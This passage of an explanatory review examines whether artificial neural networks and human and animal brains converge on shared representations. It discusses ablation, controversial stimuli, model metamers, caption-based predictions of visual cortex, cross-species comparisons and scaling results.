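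All the networks and people in the main analysis also saw similar photographs. Van Bree suggests that a network may partly reflect which features occur together in its training set, though this wouldn't by itself explain a match with brains, which don't learn from ImageNet. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner compared four networks of the same design, each trained on one kind of image (faces, places, single objects or complex scenes). The networks still shared some dimensions, and these were the most brain-like. This weakens the idea that one particular dataset produces the shared dimensions, but people took all of the photographs, so the datasets may still have relevant features in common.

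A universality score depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner give the example of a set of networks trained to count red pixels. The count would be universal within that set but would have little in common with other networks or the brain. Their own set contains conventional networks trained on natural images, so they leave open whether the same dimensions would appear in more unusual systems.

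These results also don't show why the dimensions are shared. The dimensions might be an efficient way to encode natural images, or they might represent the objects, materials and lighting that produced the images. Only the second explanation is close to the Platonic hypothesis, and the results don't favour it over the first.

### Removing dimensions from networks

A dimension can be present in a system without affecting what the system does. To find out whether a network uses a dimension, researchers can remove it and measure how much performance drops. If x is the layer's response to an image, μ is its average response and v is a direction of length 1, the altered response is

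x′ = x − [(x − μ) · v] v

In the earlier example of four pictures, the network's response to the cat was (2, 1) and its response to the car was (−2, 1). Removing the first dimension changes both to (0, 1), so later layers could no longer distinguish the cat from the car. They could still distinguish the cat from the dog, because the response to the dog becomes (0, −1).

Such tests sometimes show that a clearly detectable dimension is unnecessary. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes recurrent networks in which one direction tracked the motion of a stimulus and another tracked its colour. Each explained more than three quarters of the variance in what it tracked, yet removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. Presumably the necessary information was also available elsewhere in the networks.

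The most direct evidence that shared features matter comes from language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared five models and removed either units that recurred across them or units that didn't. Removing the recurring units increased prediction errors much more, at every stage of training. This suggests that at least some shared units are important for prediction, but the experiment tested single units rather than dimensions and included no brain data.

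A similar test for vision could remove a network's ten most universal dimensions and let the later layers run as usual. Removing any ten dimensions may do some damage, so the test would need a control. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), for example, compares removing dimensions that encode a quantity with removing an equal number of others. In the vision test, the control dimensions should also match the shared ones in variance, since shared dimensions tend to vary more. If removing the shared dimensions did no more harm than removing the control dimensions, the shared ones would be poor candidates for what vision requires.

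Researchers could also use brain data to choose what to remove. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, predicted individual network units from macaque IT activity. Even networks that explained about half the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict, whereas predictions between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. Only the units that IT activity predicted were relevant to behaviour. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) defines the two groups as the 20 per cent of units that neurons predict best and the 20 per cent they predict worst. These groups would be natural targets for a removal test.

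### Driving neurons with synthetic images

Researchers can create images that should change a single dimension in a human brain, although they can't remove that dimension. They fit an encoding model to recorded responses, search for an image that the model predicts will strongly activate chosen neurons or voxels, and show that image to the person or animal.

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) did this with fMRI. The researchers used the predicted responses of four people to design images for several visual regions, then showed the images to four other people. Images designed for V3, a fairly early visual area, activated it more than the other images did. The same was true of two regions that respond most to bodies and to faces. In a region involved in processing scenes, the difference was in the expected direction but not significant.

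Experiments on single neurons can be more precise. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* started with each neuron's most exciting image and created variations that a model predicted would keep the neuron active. Randomly altered images were closer to the original pixel by pixel but produced only 55 per cent as much activity as these variations, so the model had captured which changes matter to a neuron.

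These experiments show that network features can be used to control brain activity, which is stronger evidence than predicting responses to ordinary photographs. But none of them tests whether shared dimensions control it better than idiosyncratic ones. Researchers could test this by building one set of images from each kind of dimension, with equal predicted effects, and comparing the responses. The method in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) might work for this, because it slightly alters natural photographs to change the activity of a whole population of IT neurons.

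The choice of image generator can affect which images a neuron appears to prefer. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used neurons' responses to guide image searches in two generators, one for textures and one for realistic objects. For the same neuron, the two searches often produced images that looked different but shared important local features. Neurons in V1 and V4 matched the textures better, while those in posterior IT matched both. Researchers who use only one generator could therefore mistake its style for the brain's preference.

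Researchers can also look for image changes that should not affect the brain's response. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) presents different images for which encoding models from several families all predict the same cortical responses. If people's brains responded differently to these images, they would have to represent something that all of those models miss.

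Researchers can control a neuron's activity without showing that the brain uses it. To show that, they would also need to change a shared dimension, keep brightness, texture and the other dimensions as constant as possible, and test whether people or animals behave differently, for example by choosing a different object as the odd one out of three.

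## Experiments with stimuli on which networks disagree

Many networks predict brain responses to ordinary photographs and sentences about equally well, but their scores can't tell us whether they do so for the same reason. Stimuli that the networks represent differently are more informative. If seven networks represent a set of sentences in seven conflicting ways, they can't all match the brain, so the brain's response should be evidence against some of them. This follows Platt's advice to run experiments whose outcomes exclude a hypothesis.

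The individuality hypothesis holds that each network has features of its own and that at least one network's own features also occur in the brain. If so, one network should still match the brain on stimuli where the networks disagree. The universality hypothesis, as CCN announced it for its debate, holds that networks share with the brain only what they share with one another, so it predicts that no network will match the brain on those stimuli. Chen and Bonner found almost no features that match the brain but are not shared across networks, which favours universality.

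In this example with invented numbers, each network's response to a stimulus is the sum of a part that all networks share and an unrelated part of its own. On ordinary stimuli, the shared part has a variance of 4 and each network's own part has a variance of 1, so any two networks correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. A researcher then finds stimuli on which these variances are swapped, and the correlation falls to 0.2. The brain data contain noise with a variance of 1. The table shows each network's correlation with the brain in three possible cases.

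| What the brain responses contain, besides noise | Network A, ordinary stimuli | Network A, low-agreement stimuli | Other networks, ordinary stimuli | Other networks, low-agreement stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared part | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| The shared part and network A's own part | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| The shared part and a part (variance 1) that no tested network has | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

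In the middle row, using low-agreement stimuli instead of ordinary ones increases network A's lead over the others from 0.18 to 0.73. But the top and bottom rows look much alike. The extra part in the bottom row might be unique to brains, or it might occur in a network that nobody tested.

Researchers from both sides of the 2025 debate, including Hosseini, Feather and Golan, have run experiments of this sort.

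### Sentences and images sorted by agreement

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues sorted natural stimuli by how similarly different networks represent them. The paper is a December 2024 preprint with no later version.

Researchers began with seven language models and a collection of 8,409 sentences, from which they chose 200 that the models represented very differently. They then recorded the brain responses of eight people reading those sentences. No model predicted the responses well. If one of the seven had been the best model of how people process language, it could have stood out here, because the models differed so much on these sentences.

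A uniformly poor result could have many causes, so the next experiment compared sets of sentences that differed in how much the models agreed on them. Twelve people read 80 high-agreement sentences, 80 random ones and 80 low-agreement ones. Five of the seven models predicted responses to the high-agreement sentences significantly better. Hosseini's group then repeated the comparison with images, using seven vision models and four participants, and all seven models did significantly better on the high-agreement images.

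They also ran the test in reverse, sorting stimuli by how far people's brain responses agreed, and found that the networks' agreement followed the same order. Universality predicts this too, because a feature that every capable system shares should produce agreement among brains as well as among networks.

Hosseini and colleagues checked whether noisy data or strange sentences could explain the low scores on sentences where networks disagree. These sentences were not outliers in their linguistic properties, and brain responses to them were about as reliable as responses to random sentences. The experiment with images also makes an explanation specific to language less likely.

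The researchers conclude that the similarity between networks and brains "is a consequence of convergence onto the same representations". Their experiments support a weaker claim, that networks predict the brain better on stimuli where the networks agree. The researchers selected stimuli but did not change the representations in the networks or the brains, so some other difference between the sets of stimuli could explain the result.

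### What the drop in scores establishes

Part of the drop may be a matter of arithmetic. If seven networks correlate with one another at ρ, the average of their correlations with any brain area can't exceed

√((1 + 6ρ) / 7)

The limit is 0.91 when ρ is 0.8 and 0.56 when ρ is 0.2. Networks that disagree with one another can't all match the same brain closely, whichever hypothesis is true. An encoding model loosens this limit because it can pick out the parts of each network that agree with the others. Even the individuality hypothesis predicts that six of the seven networks will do worse on low-agreement stimuli. The two hypotheses differ in their predictions for the best network's score, so the failure of all seven networks on the 200 sentences is better evidence for universality than the drop in five of seven models in the later experiment.

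That failure would be weak evidence for universality if the right model was missing from the seven. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally probable, and all seven models would fail with probability 0.95 if universality is true. Suppose also that if individuality is true, there is a 0.3 chance that the seven include the right model and a 0.8 chance that the experiment would then detect it. All seven would fail with probability 0.76 under individuality, so their failure would raise the probability of universality only from 0.50 to 0.56. If the chance of including the right model were 0.9, the same result would raise it to 0.77. Seven language models trained on written text are a narrow sample of possible models of language, so 0.56 seems closer to the truth than 0.77.

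If the reliability check shows that people's brains respond to the low-agreement sentences as repeatably as to any others, the brain represents something about those sentences that none of the seven models captures. That would be a problem for the claim that capable systems share most of their representations, unless the models were not capable enough. It would not contradict the hypothesis as CCN defined it, because that hypothesis concerns only what networks share.

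High agreement between models may also reflect coarse distinctions that are easy to predict, as it might for the dimensions that Chen and Bonner studied. For example, one set of 80 sentences could be half recipes and half court rulings, and another could be all court rulings. Any reasonable language model separates recipes from rulings, so the models would agree more about the mixed set, and a regression could learn this contrast from few sentences. The mixed set would then score higher on both model agreement and brain prediction, even if the models and the brain agreed about rulings too. Checking the properties of individual sentences would not necessarily reveal this problem, because it depends on how the sentences differ from one another.

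Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, make the related criticism that Hosseini's group scored agreement for sets of sentences, so networks can count as agreeing or disagreeing on the same sentence depending on which others are in the set.

Alternatively, the low-agreement sentences may expose a weakness common to all seven models. Each model might handle a rare abbreviation badly and in its own way, while people understand it. The models would then disagree with one another and fail to match the brain because of poor training, and better models might agree with one another and with people. Researchers could test this by running newer language models on the same 200 sentences and comparing them with the existing brain data. If the newer models agree more on those sentences and also predict the brain responses better,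 the original failure was due to the limits of the earlier models. That outcome would favour convergence, though in a different way from the original result.

### Agreement about single stimuli

Saha's group developed a score for each stimulus separately, in three steps:

1. Rotate or reflect each network's table of activations until it lies as close as possible to the average of all the tables. Recompute the average and repeat until it settles.
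2. Apply the same rotations to new stimuli that played no part in the first step.
3. For each new stimulus, compute the cosine similarity between its activity patterns in every pair of networks. The average over all pairs is the stimulus's score.

A stimulus's score therefore doesn't depend on the other test stimuli, although it still depends on the ones used to find the rotations.

The method could match individual images across 21 vision networks with different architectures. Given an image's pattern in one network, the nearest of 5,000 candidate patterns in another belonged to the same image 64 to 87 per cent of the time. The networks' values on each dimension correlated at only about 0.35 to 0.53, so images could be matched even when their patterns differed considerably in detail.

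Saha and colleagues found that much the same images caused disagreement whichever networks they compared. Images that divided convolutional networks also tended to divide transformers, and images that divided small networks tended to divide large ones. How much an image divided untrained networks was largely unrelated to how much it divided trained ones, so the pattern comes from learning.

The networks agreed most about typical examples of a category and about images to which many networks gave the same label, right or wrong. They agreed least about images that looked ambiguous, cluttered or unusual, whereas Hosseini's group had found the opposite for clutter. Agreement was not significantly related to how memorable, nameable or recognizable people found an image, so the images that networks disagreed about, though difficult for networks, were not measurably difficult for people.

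Networks agreed most on sentences about everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair, and least on technical statements, fragments and scraps of web text. With word frequency and meaning controlled for, agreement was still slightly higher for sentences that were more predictable (a correlation of 0.19) or easier to picture (0.14). These small effects lend some support to the objection that high-agreement stimuli are the easy ones. A fair comparison would match the high- and low-agreement sets for predictability and typicality.

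The clearest conflict with Hosseini's results is in the reverse test. Saha and colleagues applied their score to the fMRI responses of four people who had all seen the same 1,000 photographs. Images that people's brains agreed on in one early visual area tended to be the ones they agreed on in other early areas, and the same was true among higher areas. But how much brains agreed on an image was barely related to how much networks agreed on it, even in the high-level areas that should most resemble object classifiers.

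Noise could explain some of this, since the scores come from only four people. It can't easily explain all of it, because pure noise would not have made the scores consistent within each group of areas. But that consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the areas were measured in the same four people, and a lapse of attention during one photograph would affect several areas at once. The comparison also mixes differences between individuals of one species with differences in network design, and there is no strong reason why the same images should reveal both. The result weakens the reverse test but leaves open whether networks predict the brain better on images about which the networks agree.

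Agreement among models of one kind of data carries over to models of another. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* selected images by how closely vision models with different training objectives agreed about each one. Images with high agreement aligned up to twice as well with language models' representations. Separately trained vision and language models share enough structure that Saha's method, after fitting rotations on 800 image-caption pairs, could use them to find the right image for a caption among 200 candidates 54 per cent of the time. CLIP, a network trained specifically to match images with text, managed 52.5 per cent, but it was much better at finding the right caption for an image (58 per cent, against 41.5 for Saha's method).

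These findings fit universality, since text also seems to convey the features that vision models share. They fit the shared-data explanation just as well, because people produced both the photographs and the captions.

### Images designed to divide two networks

Instead of searching a collection for disputed stimuli, researchers can create them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until two networks gave the image different labels with high confidence. Suppose the aim is an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3. The search maximizes the smallest of four numbers:

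min{ P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

P_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to the image containing a 7, and the other terms are defined the same way. If A assigns 0.90 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B assigns 0.85 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7, the score is 0.85. Golan's group counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

When two networks label the same image differently, at least one of them must differ from people, whatever people see. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct label, which matters because an image built from noise may not have one.

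The main experiment tested nine models trained to recognize handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images (20 for each pair of models) and 100 ordinary ones. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings, averaged over people.

Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they were trained only to map images to labels. When two of these disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, and neither label was right. The exceptions were mainly networks trained on deliberately misleading images. Generative models instead estimate how probable the image would be as an example of each digit. When a generative model disagreed with a discriminative one, people nearly always recognized the digit the generative model had chosen. Analysis by Synthesis, a generative model, predicted people's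 ratings best overall.

This result illustrates the problem of the missing model unusually clearly. If Golan's group had tested only ordinary discriminative networks, all of them would have failed on the stimuli where they disagreed, as the universality hypothesis predicts. When the group added a different type of model, it matched people better than the others did, as individuality predicts. But it still fell significantly short of the noise ceiling, so it wasn't the right model of people either.

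Analysis by Synthesis also differs from the other models in having a separate network for each digit. To test whether this explained its advantage, Golan and colleagues built a discriminative model from ten separate networks, but the change did not make it match people any better. Analysis by Synthesis also kept its advantage when the search for stimuli started from real digits instead of noise.

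In a further experiment with small photographs of animals and vehicles, 60 people judged images on which seven models disagreed. The model that best predicted their judgments overall was a hybrid trained with both a discriminative and a generative objective. It beat a model with the same architecture but only the discriminative objective, so architecture can't explain the gap between them. The added objective may not explain all of it, because the hybrid also refined its representation of each image over 20 steps before classifying it.

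These experiments measured what people reported seeing, not brain activity, and two systems could give an image the same label while representing it differently. Each model was also a single trained network, so some disagreements may have come from its random starting weights. But if two systems label an image differently, their processing must differ somewhere. The controversial images are therefore good evidence against the idea that high accuracy on a task forces networks and people to treat all images alike.

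### Inputs that a network treats as equivalent

A network's similarity to people can also fail in a way that no disagreement about labels would reveal. Two physically different stimuli are metamers if an observer can't tell them apart. Certain mixtures of coloured light, for example, look identical to people although their wavelengths differ. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for networks:

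1. Present a natural image or sound to a network and store the activations at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and change it gradually until it produces nearly the same activations at that stage.
3. Ask people what the result shows, or which word it contains.

All later stages depend only on the matched stage, so the network gives both inputs the same label. If people ignore the differences that the network ignores, they should also put both inputs in the same category.

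People recognized metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Their accuracy was close to chance when they sorted metamers from the latest stages of ten standard vision networks into 16 categories, and many of these images looked like noise. Late-stage metamers from two speech-recognition networks were also hard to recognize, as were those from networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture.

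Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of a standard network were mostly unrecognizable to the others too. Across 219 stages of vision networks, other networks largely recognized the same metamers that people did. The networks therefore ignore differences that people and other networks do not.

Although Feather argued against universality in the debate, this result supports half of the universality hypothesis, namely that what is peculiar to one network is absent from people. But the result is hard to reconcile with universal agreement, because networks that perform the same task well differ in which inputs they treat as equivalent.

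Some changes to training and architecture reduce the disagreement. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even after they have been slightly altered to fool it, made metamers more recognizable to people and to other networks. Changing AlexNet to reduce the distortions that arise when it shrinks its internal image had the same effect, though only at intermediate stages. A version of AlexNet with a first stage modelled on V1 was about as hard to fool as this one, but its metamers were less recognizable. Removing a network's peculiarities seems to bring it closer to both other networks and people, as we would expect if they converge on the same representations. But for every network tested, metamers from late stages remained less recognizable than natural images.

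Brain-prediction scores barely reflected these differences. The first five vision networks that Feather's group tested included those ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score when the work began. Across 26 vision networks, brain-prediction scores for V4 and IT correlated modestly with how recognizable the networks' metamers were, and the correlations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the auditory networks, the correlation across the whole auditory cortex was −0.06.

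Failing this test shows that a network's representation is not enough to explain how people recognize things, though the brain might still contain that representation alongside others. Passing would show little by itself, because a network that only copied its input would pass. Metamers are also not evidence for any particular explanation of the mismatch, since the search may find some of a network's metamers more easily than others.

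People might have peculiar metamers of their own, in which case the mismatch would be normal for recognition systems. Feather and colleagues could not generate human metamers, because that would require access to the brain's responses and wiring. They doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, because changes to training and architecture reduced them. A newer method, *MAME*, uses people's perceptual feedback to search for metamers and could help settle the question.

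### Why natural and synthetic stimuli can give opposite verdicts

No model stood out in the experiments with natural stimuli on which models disagreed, but one model did better than the others on the controversial digits, which were synthetic. These results can both be correct, because features that occur together in natural images can occur separately in synthetic ones.

Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. Owners photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so this network could be very accurate. On ordinary photographs, it would nearly always agree with a network that uses the animal's shape, and both would predict people's answers. Their few disagreements may come from minor details that people ignore, so neither network would predict people's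 answers better in those cases. A synthetic image can combine the shape of a cat with the traces of a professional camera, and then only the network that uses shape would match people's answers.

Synthetic images may also be so unlike the training data that every network responds arbitrarily, which hides real differences in how well the networks handle natural images. In the experiment with small photographs, VGG-16, a network first trained on ImageNet, best predicted people's judgments of ordinary images but came fourth when the test included controversial images. Similarly, the generative models of digits did worse than the discriminative ones on ordinary digits.

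The two methods also sample stimuli differently. Testing with a set of natural sentences measures agreement on stimuli that people and networks are likely to encounter. An optimization procedure searches an enormous space of images for cases where agreement fails, and it can find them even if they almost never occur naturally.

A defender of universal convergence could therefore restrict the claim to natural stimuli, since noise-like images are not part of the world the systems are supposed to capture. This restriction is reasonable for metamers that look like noise, but less convincing for a digit that people read easily and a discriminative network gets wrong. It also makes the claim much less interesting, because a system that has captured the structure of the world should cope with new combinations of familiar features. Golan and colleagues consider tests with natural stimuli necessary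 but not sufficient, because a flexible network with the wrong mechanism can still learn to predict people's labels on images like those in its training set.

### A more decisive experiment

CCN asked the participants in its debate which empirical tests would settle the matter. A stronger version of Hosseini's experiment would combine natural and synthetic stimuli and deal with the missing model, the easy features and the common weakness in advance:

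1. **Choose varied networks before recording any brain data.** They should include convolutional, transformer and recurrent networks, with discriminative, generative and adversarial training. Each type needs several copies with different starting weights, to separate the effects of design from those of chance.
2. **Select stimuli with some of the copies and test the others.** A stimulus that divides the first group should also divide the second. Otherwise the disagreement belongs to particular copies and says nothing about the types.
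3. **Match the sets.** High-agreement and low-agreement stimuli should be equally predictable, typical and cluttered, and each set should be equally varied. A third set should contain synthetic images that people can recognize.
4. **Rehearse with a known answer.** As Han and colleagues did, put a known network in the brain's place, but add realistic noise. Then remove that network's type from the candidates, to learn what the results look like when the right model is missing.
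5. **Compare people with one another.** On each set, measure how well one person's brain responses predict another's. This gives a standard for the networks' scores.

The comparison between people determines how to interpret a failure of all the networks.

| Result on low-agreement stimuli | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| One type of network predicts the brain well, in every copy and on new stimuli | Individuality is right about these stimuli |
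| No network predicts the brain well, but other people's brains do | People share features that the tested networks lack, as universality allows, or the right model is still missing |
| Neither networks nor other people's brains predict well | The responses contain too little common signal to test either hypothesis |
| All types of network predict the brain well | The networks disagree about features that don't matter for predicting the brain |

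The second result would need a follow-up. Researchers could train networks directly on the brain responses to half of the low-agreement stimuli and test them on the other half. If these networks succeeded, networks would be able to learn the missing features, and researchers could look for an ordinary task that produces them. If they found one, a network trained on that task would match the brain where other capable networks do not, and individuality would be right. Universality would gain support only if a wide search of tasks and architectures kept failing to find such a network, because each failure would make it less likely that one exists.

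## Experiments that vary data, senses, species and scale

A resemblance between a network and the human brain could come from the structure of the world or from shared circumstances, such as human-made data. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the circumstances. They can train a network on images that no ordinary photographer framed, replace sight with another sense, or compare the network with an animal that has different needs. If the universal claim is true, the match should persist as long as the network is capable and still receives the relevant information. If the match comes from shared circumstances, as the Umwelt hypothesis holds, it should weaken as those circumstances diverge.

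A match between a network and the brain is easier to interpret when it persists after a change in training data than when it weakens. Satellite images differ from holiday photographs both in who chose them and in what they show. A network trained on satellite images might fail to predict the brain's responses to faces simply because its training images contained no faces.

### Training on satellite images and cells

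In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They used encoding models to predict fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset and recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond.

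| Factor | What varied | Average fMRI encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | One network with 7 billion weights, tested at successive stages | Rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09, with half the final score reached after about 2 per cent of training |
| Size | Four networks with 21 million to 1.1 billion weights, trained on the same 1.7 billion images | 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, from smallest to largest |
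| Type of image | Three networks with 300 million weights, each trained on 10 million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells | Rose with training for all three types, but was highest for everyday photographs |

The scores are low because they average over many voxels. The best voxel reached 0.45. Size made the most difference in higher-level areas, which also took the most training to match. The network matched early visual areas quickly and parts of the prefrontal cortex much later. This order roughly followed human development, since the areas it matched last are those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88).

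The results for image type matter most for the universal claim. Training on microscope images of cells, which contain no horizons, faces or furniture, still made the network more like the human brain, so the match can't come entirely from training on everyday photographs. But some of the gain may come from the regression, since almost any training could give it more varied features to combine.

Everyday photographs also had an advantage in V1, as well as in areas that respond to objects and scenes. V1 neurons respond mainly to simple features such as edges, which satellite images contain too, so a lack of familiar objects is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap. Raugel and colleagues suggest that everyday photographs resemble what human brains are exposed to. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis, and it fits the revised Platonic hypothesis if the three kinds of image carry different information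 about the scenes in the test.

The researchers conclude that all three factors interact, but they compared types of image at only one network size. If the universal claim is right and the images contain enough information, a much larger network should close the gap between satellite images and everyday photographs, but whether it would is still unknown. All eight networks also shared an objective and a basic design.

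### Predicting visual cortex from captions

In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) found a match between the visual cortex and a language model trained only on text. They passed human-written captions of the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset through the model, then used its activations to predict the brain responses of people who had viewed the photographs without the captions. In many visual areas, the predictions came close to the level of agreement between one person's brain and other people's. This match might seem to be strong evidence for universal convergence, because the model had never received an image.

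Whole captions matched the brain better than their nouns or verbs alone, and better than a list of the objects in the scene. But scrambling the word order barely changed the model's representation of a caption, and the scrambled captions matched the brain about as well as the originals. The match therefore seems to depend on the combination of things and actions in a scene, not on grammar.

Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, combined six kinds of caption with five language models to predict responses to 906 photographs in brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places. The best combinations predicted these responses almost as well as vision networks did. Models further trained to represent the meaning of whole passages did better than models trained only to predict the next word.

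Human-written captions, which averaged 11 words, predicted brain responses least well. The best machine-written captions averaged about 30 words and described more visual detail. Averaging five human captions for each photograph eliminated the difference, so single human captions may have done worse only because they are noisy. In RSA, captions and vision networks each accounted for less than half of the explainable variance.

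People's judgements also suggest that meaning is what the captions and the visual areas share. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* modelled the same brain data with people's ratings of how similar the scenes were. Correlations peaked at 0.363 for ratings of the photographs and 0.353 for ratings of sentences.

### Why text is not an independent route

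A language model's information about the visual world depends on human vision, because people who can see wrote the text it receives. Before the model receives a caption, someone has looked at the photograph, picked out the objects and decided which were worth mentioning. A model that merely preserved what the writer reported would therefore already have a good deal in common with another person's high-level visual areas. Machine-written captions have the same problem, because the models that write them learn from photographs and human descriptions.

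Sight also shapes the text that language models train on. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected them to a vision network and tested them on questions about images. A small amount of text describing the visual world was crucial, though adding more soon stopped helping. Code, mathematics and academic writing also helped, mainly with reasoning about images.

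The researchers regard these abilities as support for the Platonic hypothesis. Descriptions of what people saw can't easily explain why code helps, but it helps models solve problems about pictures, which is different from resembling the visual cortex. A more direct test would remove descriptions of appearance from a model's training text and measure how much worse it then predicts activity in the visual cortex.

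Alternatively, learning a language may change the human visual cortex and make it resemble language models. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying the same models to four people and six macaques that had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The table gives the average encoding scores.

| Visual area | Vision networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
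| High-level, human | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| High-level, macaque | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Early, human | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Early, macaque (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted responses in high-level areas about as well for macaques, which have no language, as for people. Conwell and colleagues conclude that captions reflect visual structure that both species represent. They add that vision and language models may have similar representations because their internet training data overlap, not because they have learned the same things about the world.

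*Language modulates vision* (2025) argues that language does influence human visual areas. Part of its evidence comes from 33 people with brain damage, whose connections between visual and language regions were intact to varying degrees. Both conclusions could be right if language adjusts a representation that primates have even without it.

### A visual cortex without sight

Studying blind people lets researchers test brains without vision, instead of networks without vision. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, 2020) examined a region that sorts images by category in sighted people. The researchers played sounds from eight categories, such as animals, human voices and tools, to 16 people who had been blind from early in life. A sighted group heard the same sounds, and another sighted group viewed images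 from the same categories.

The researchers measured how well brain activity distinguished each pair of categories and compiled the results into a dissimilarity table for each group. The blind group's table for sounds correlated at 0.34 with the sighted group's table for images. For sighted people listening to the sounds, the correlation was only 0.10. The region's response in blind people reflected a sound's category more than its acoustic features, so part of the region's organization does not depend on visual experience.

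The remaining differences were systematic. With images, the sighted group's activity divided mainly into living and non-living things. With sounds, the blind group's activity separated humans from everything else, grouping animals with objects. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis, which predicts that different senses lead to different but orderly representations. The partial match between the groups is weaker evidence for the universal claim than a similar match between unrelated systems would be, because blind and sighted people share an evolutionary history and a culture.

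### Mice, monkeys and people

Mice are a harder test than macaques, which are close relatives of humans and have similar eyes. *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) compared mouse visual areas with the layers of VGG, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. In primates, early visual areas tend to match early layers and later areas match later ones. The mouse areas looked more like parallel branches than a sequence, although the primary visual area matched somewhat earlier layers than the rest.

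*Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways* (2023) compared one set of networks with both macaques and mice and found a similar contrast. The networks communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. The comparison revealed a distinct sequence of areas in macaques but no clear one in mice. The mouse cortex may be less hierarchical, or the networks may not have been sensitive enough to detect a weak hierarchy. Mouse neurons may also carry more information unrelated to object recognition, the focus of such networks.

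Different networks seem to fit different species best. Thobani and colleagues describe the leading model of the mouse visual cortex as an AlexNet trained with a contrastive objective on images of only 64 by 64 pixels. AlexNet has few layers by current standards, whereas larger networks with more detailed images do well on primate data. A small network with blurred input seems to suit an animal with poor eyesight, as the Umwelt hypothesis would predict. A defender of universality could reply that the claim doesn't cover mice, because they receive less visual information or aren't capable enough.

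Network rankings can differ between primate species too. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) tested five versions of a network, trained with different learning rules, against human fMRI and macaque recordings, using identical weights for both. The human and macaque results agreed for early visual areas, but the versions ranked differently in higher areas.

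This difference may not be due to species, because the recording methods and images also differed. Conwell and colleagues used the same photographs for both species, and the networks that best predicted high-level human areas tended to be the best for macaques as well. The rank correlations were moderate, at 0.53 for vision networks and 0.64 for language models, even though this study also compared fMRI with electrode recordings. No comparison of mice with primates has yet controlled the stimuli, recording method and networks well enough to show that species determines which network fits best.

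### Whether larger and better networks match the brain more closely

If capable systems converge, networks should resemble brains more as they improve. They did for several years, but in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that newer networks were becoming worse models of inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe the same pattern on Brain-Score. The fit to IT rose until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half of the neural variance, then declined. They found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys viewing different parts of natural images. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies photographs more accurately than people, matched IT no better than a 2019 network designed for mobile phones.

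Their explanation is that the most accurate networks use cues that primates ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognize the object. Beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate networks relied less on those parts. Training networks to use the same parts as people made them fit IT better, so a network can be highly accurate and still fit the brain well.

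Newer and broader results show a plateau instead of a general decline. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested over 600 networks on eight datasets from macaques and humans. The recordings came from electrodes, fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. In its simplest form, the curve they fitted is

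S = E − A × X^(−α)

where S is the alignment score and X is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computation. E is the level at which the score flattens out, and A and α determine how quickly it gets there. Suppose that E is 0.55, A is 1 and α is 0.2. Going from a thousand training images to a million would raise the score from 0.30 to 0.49, but going from a million to a billion would raise it only to 0.53.

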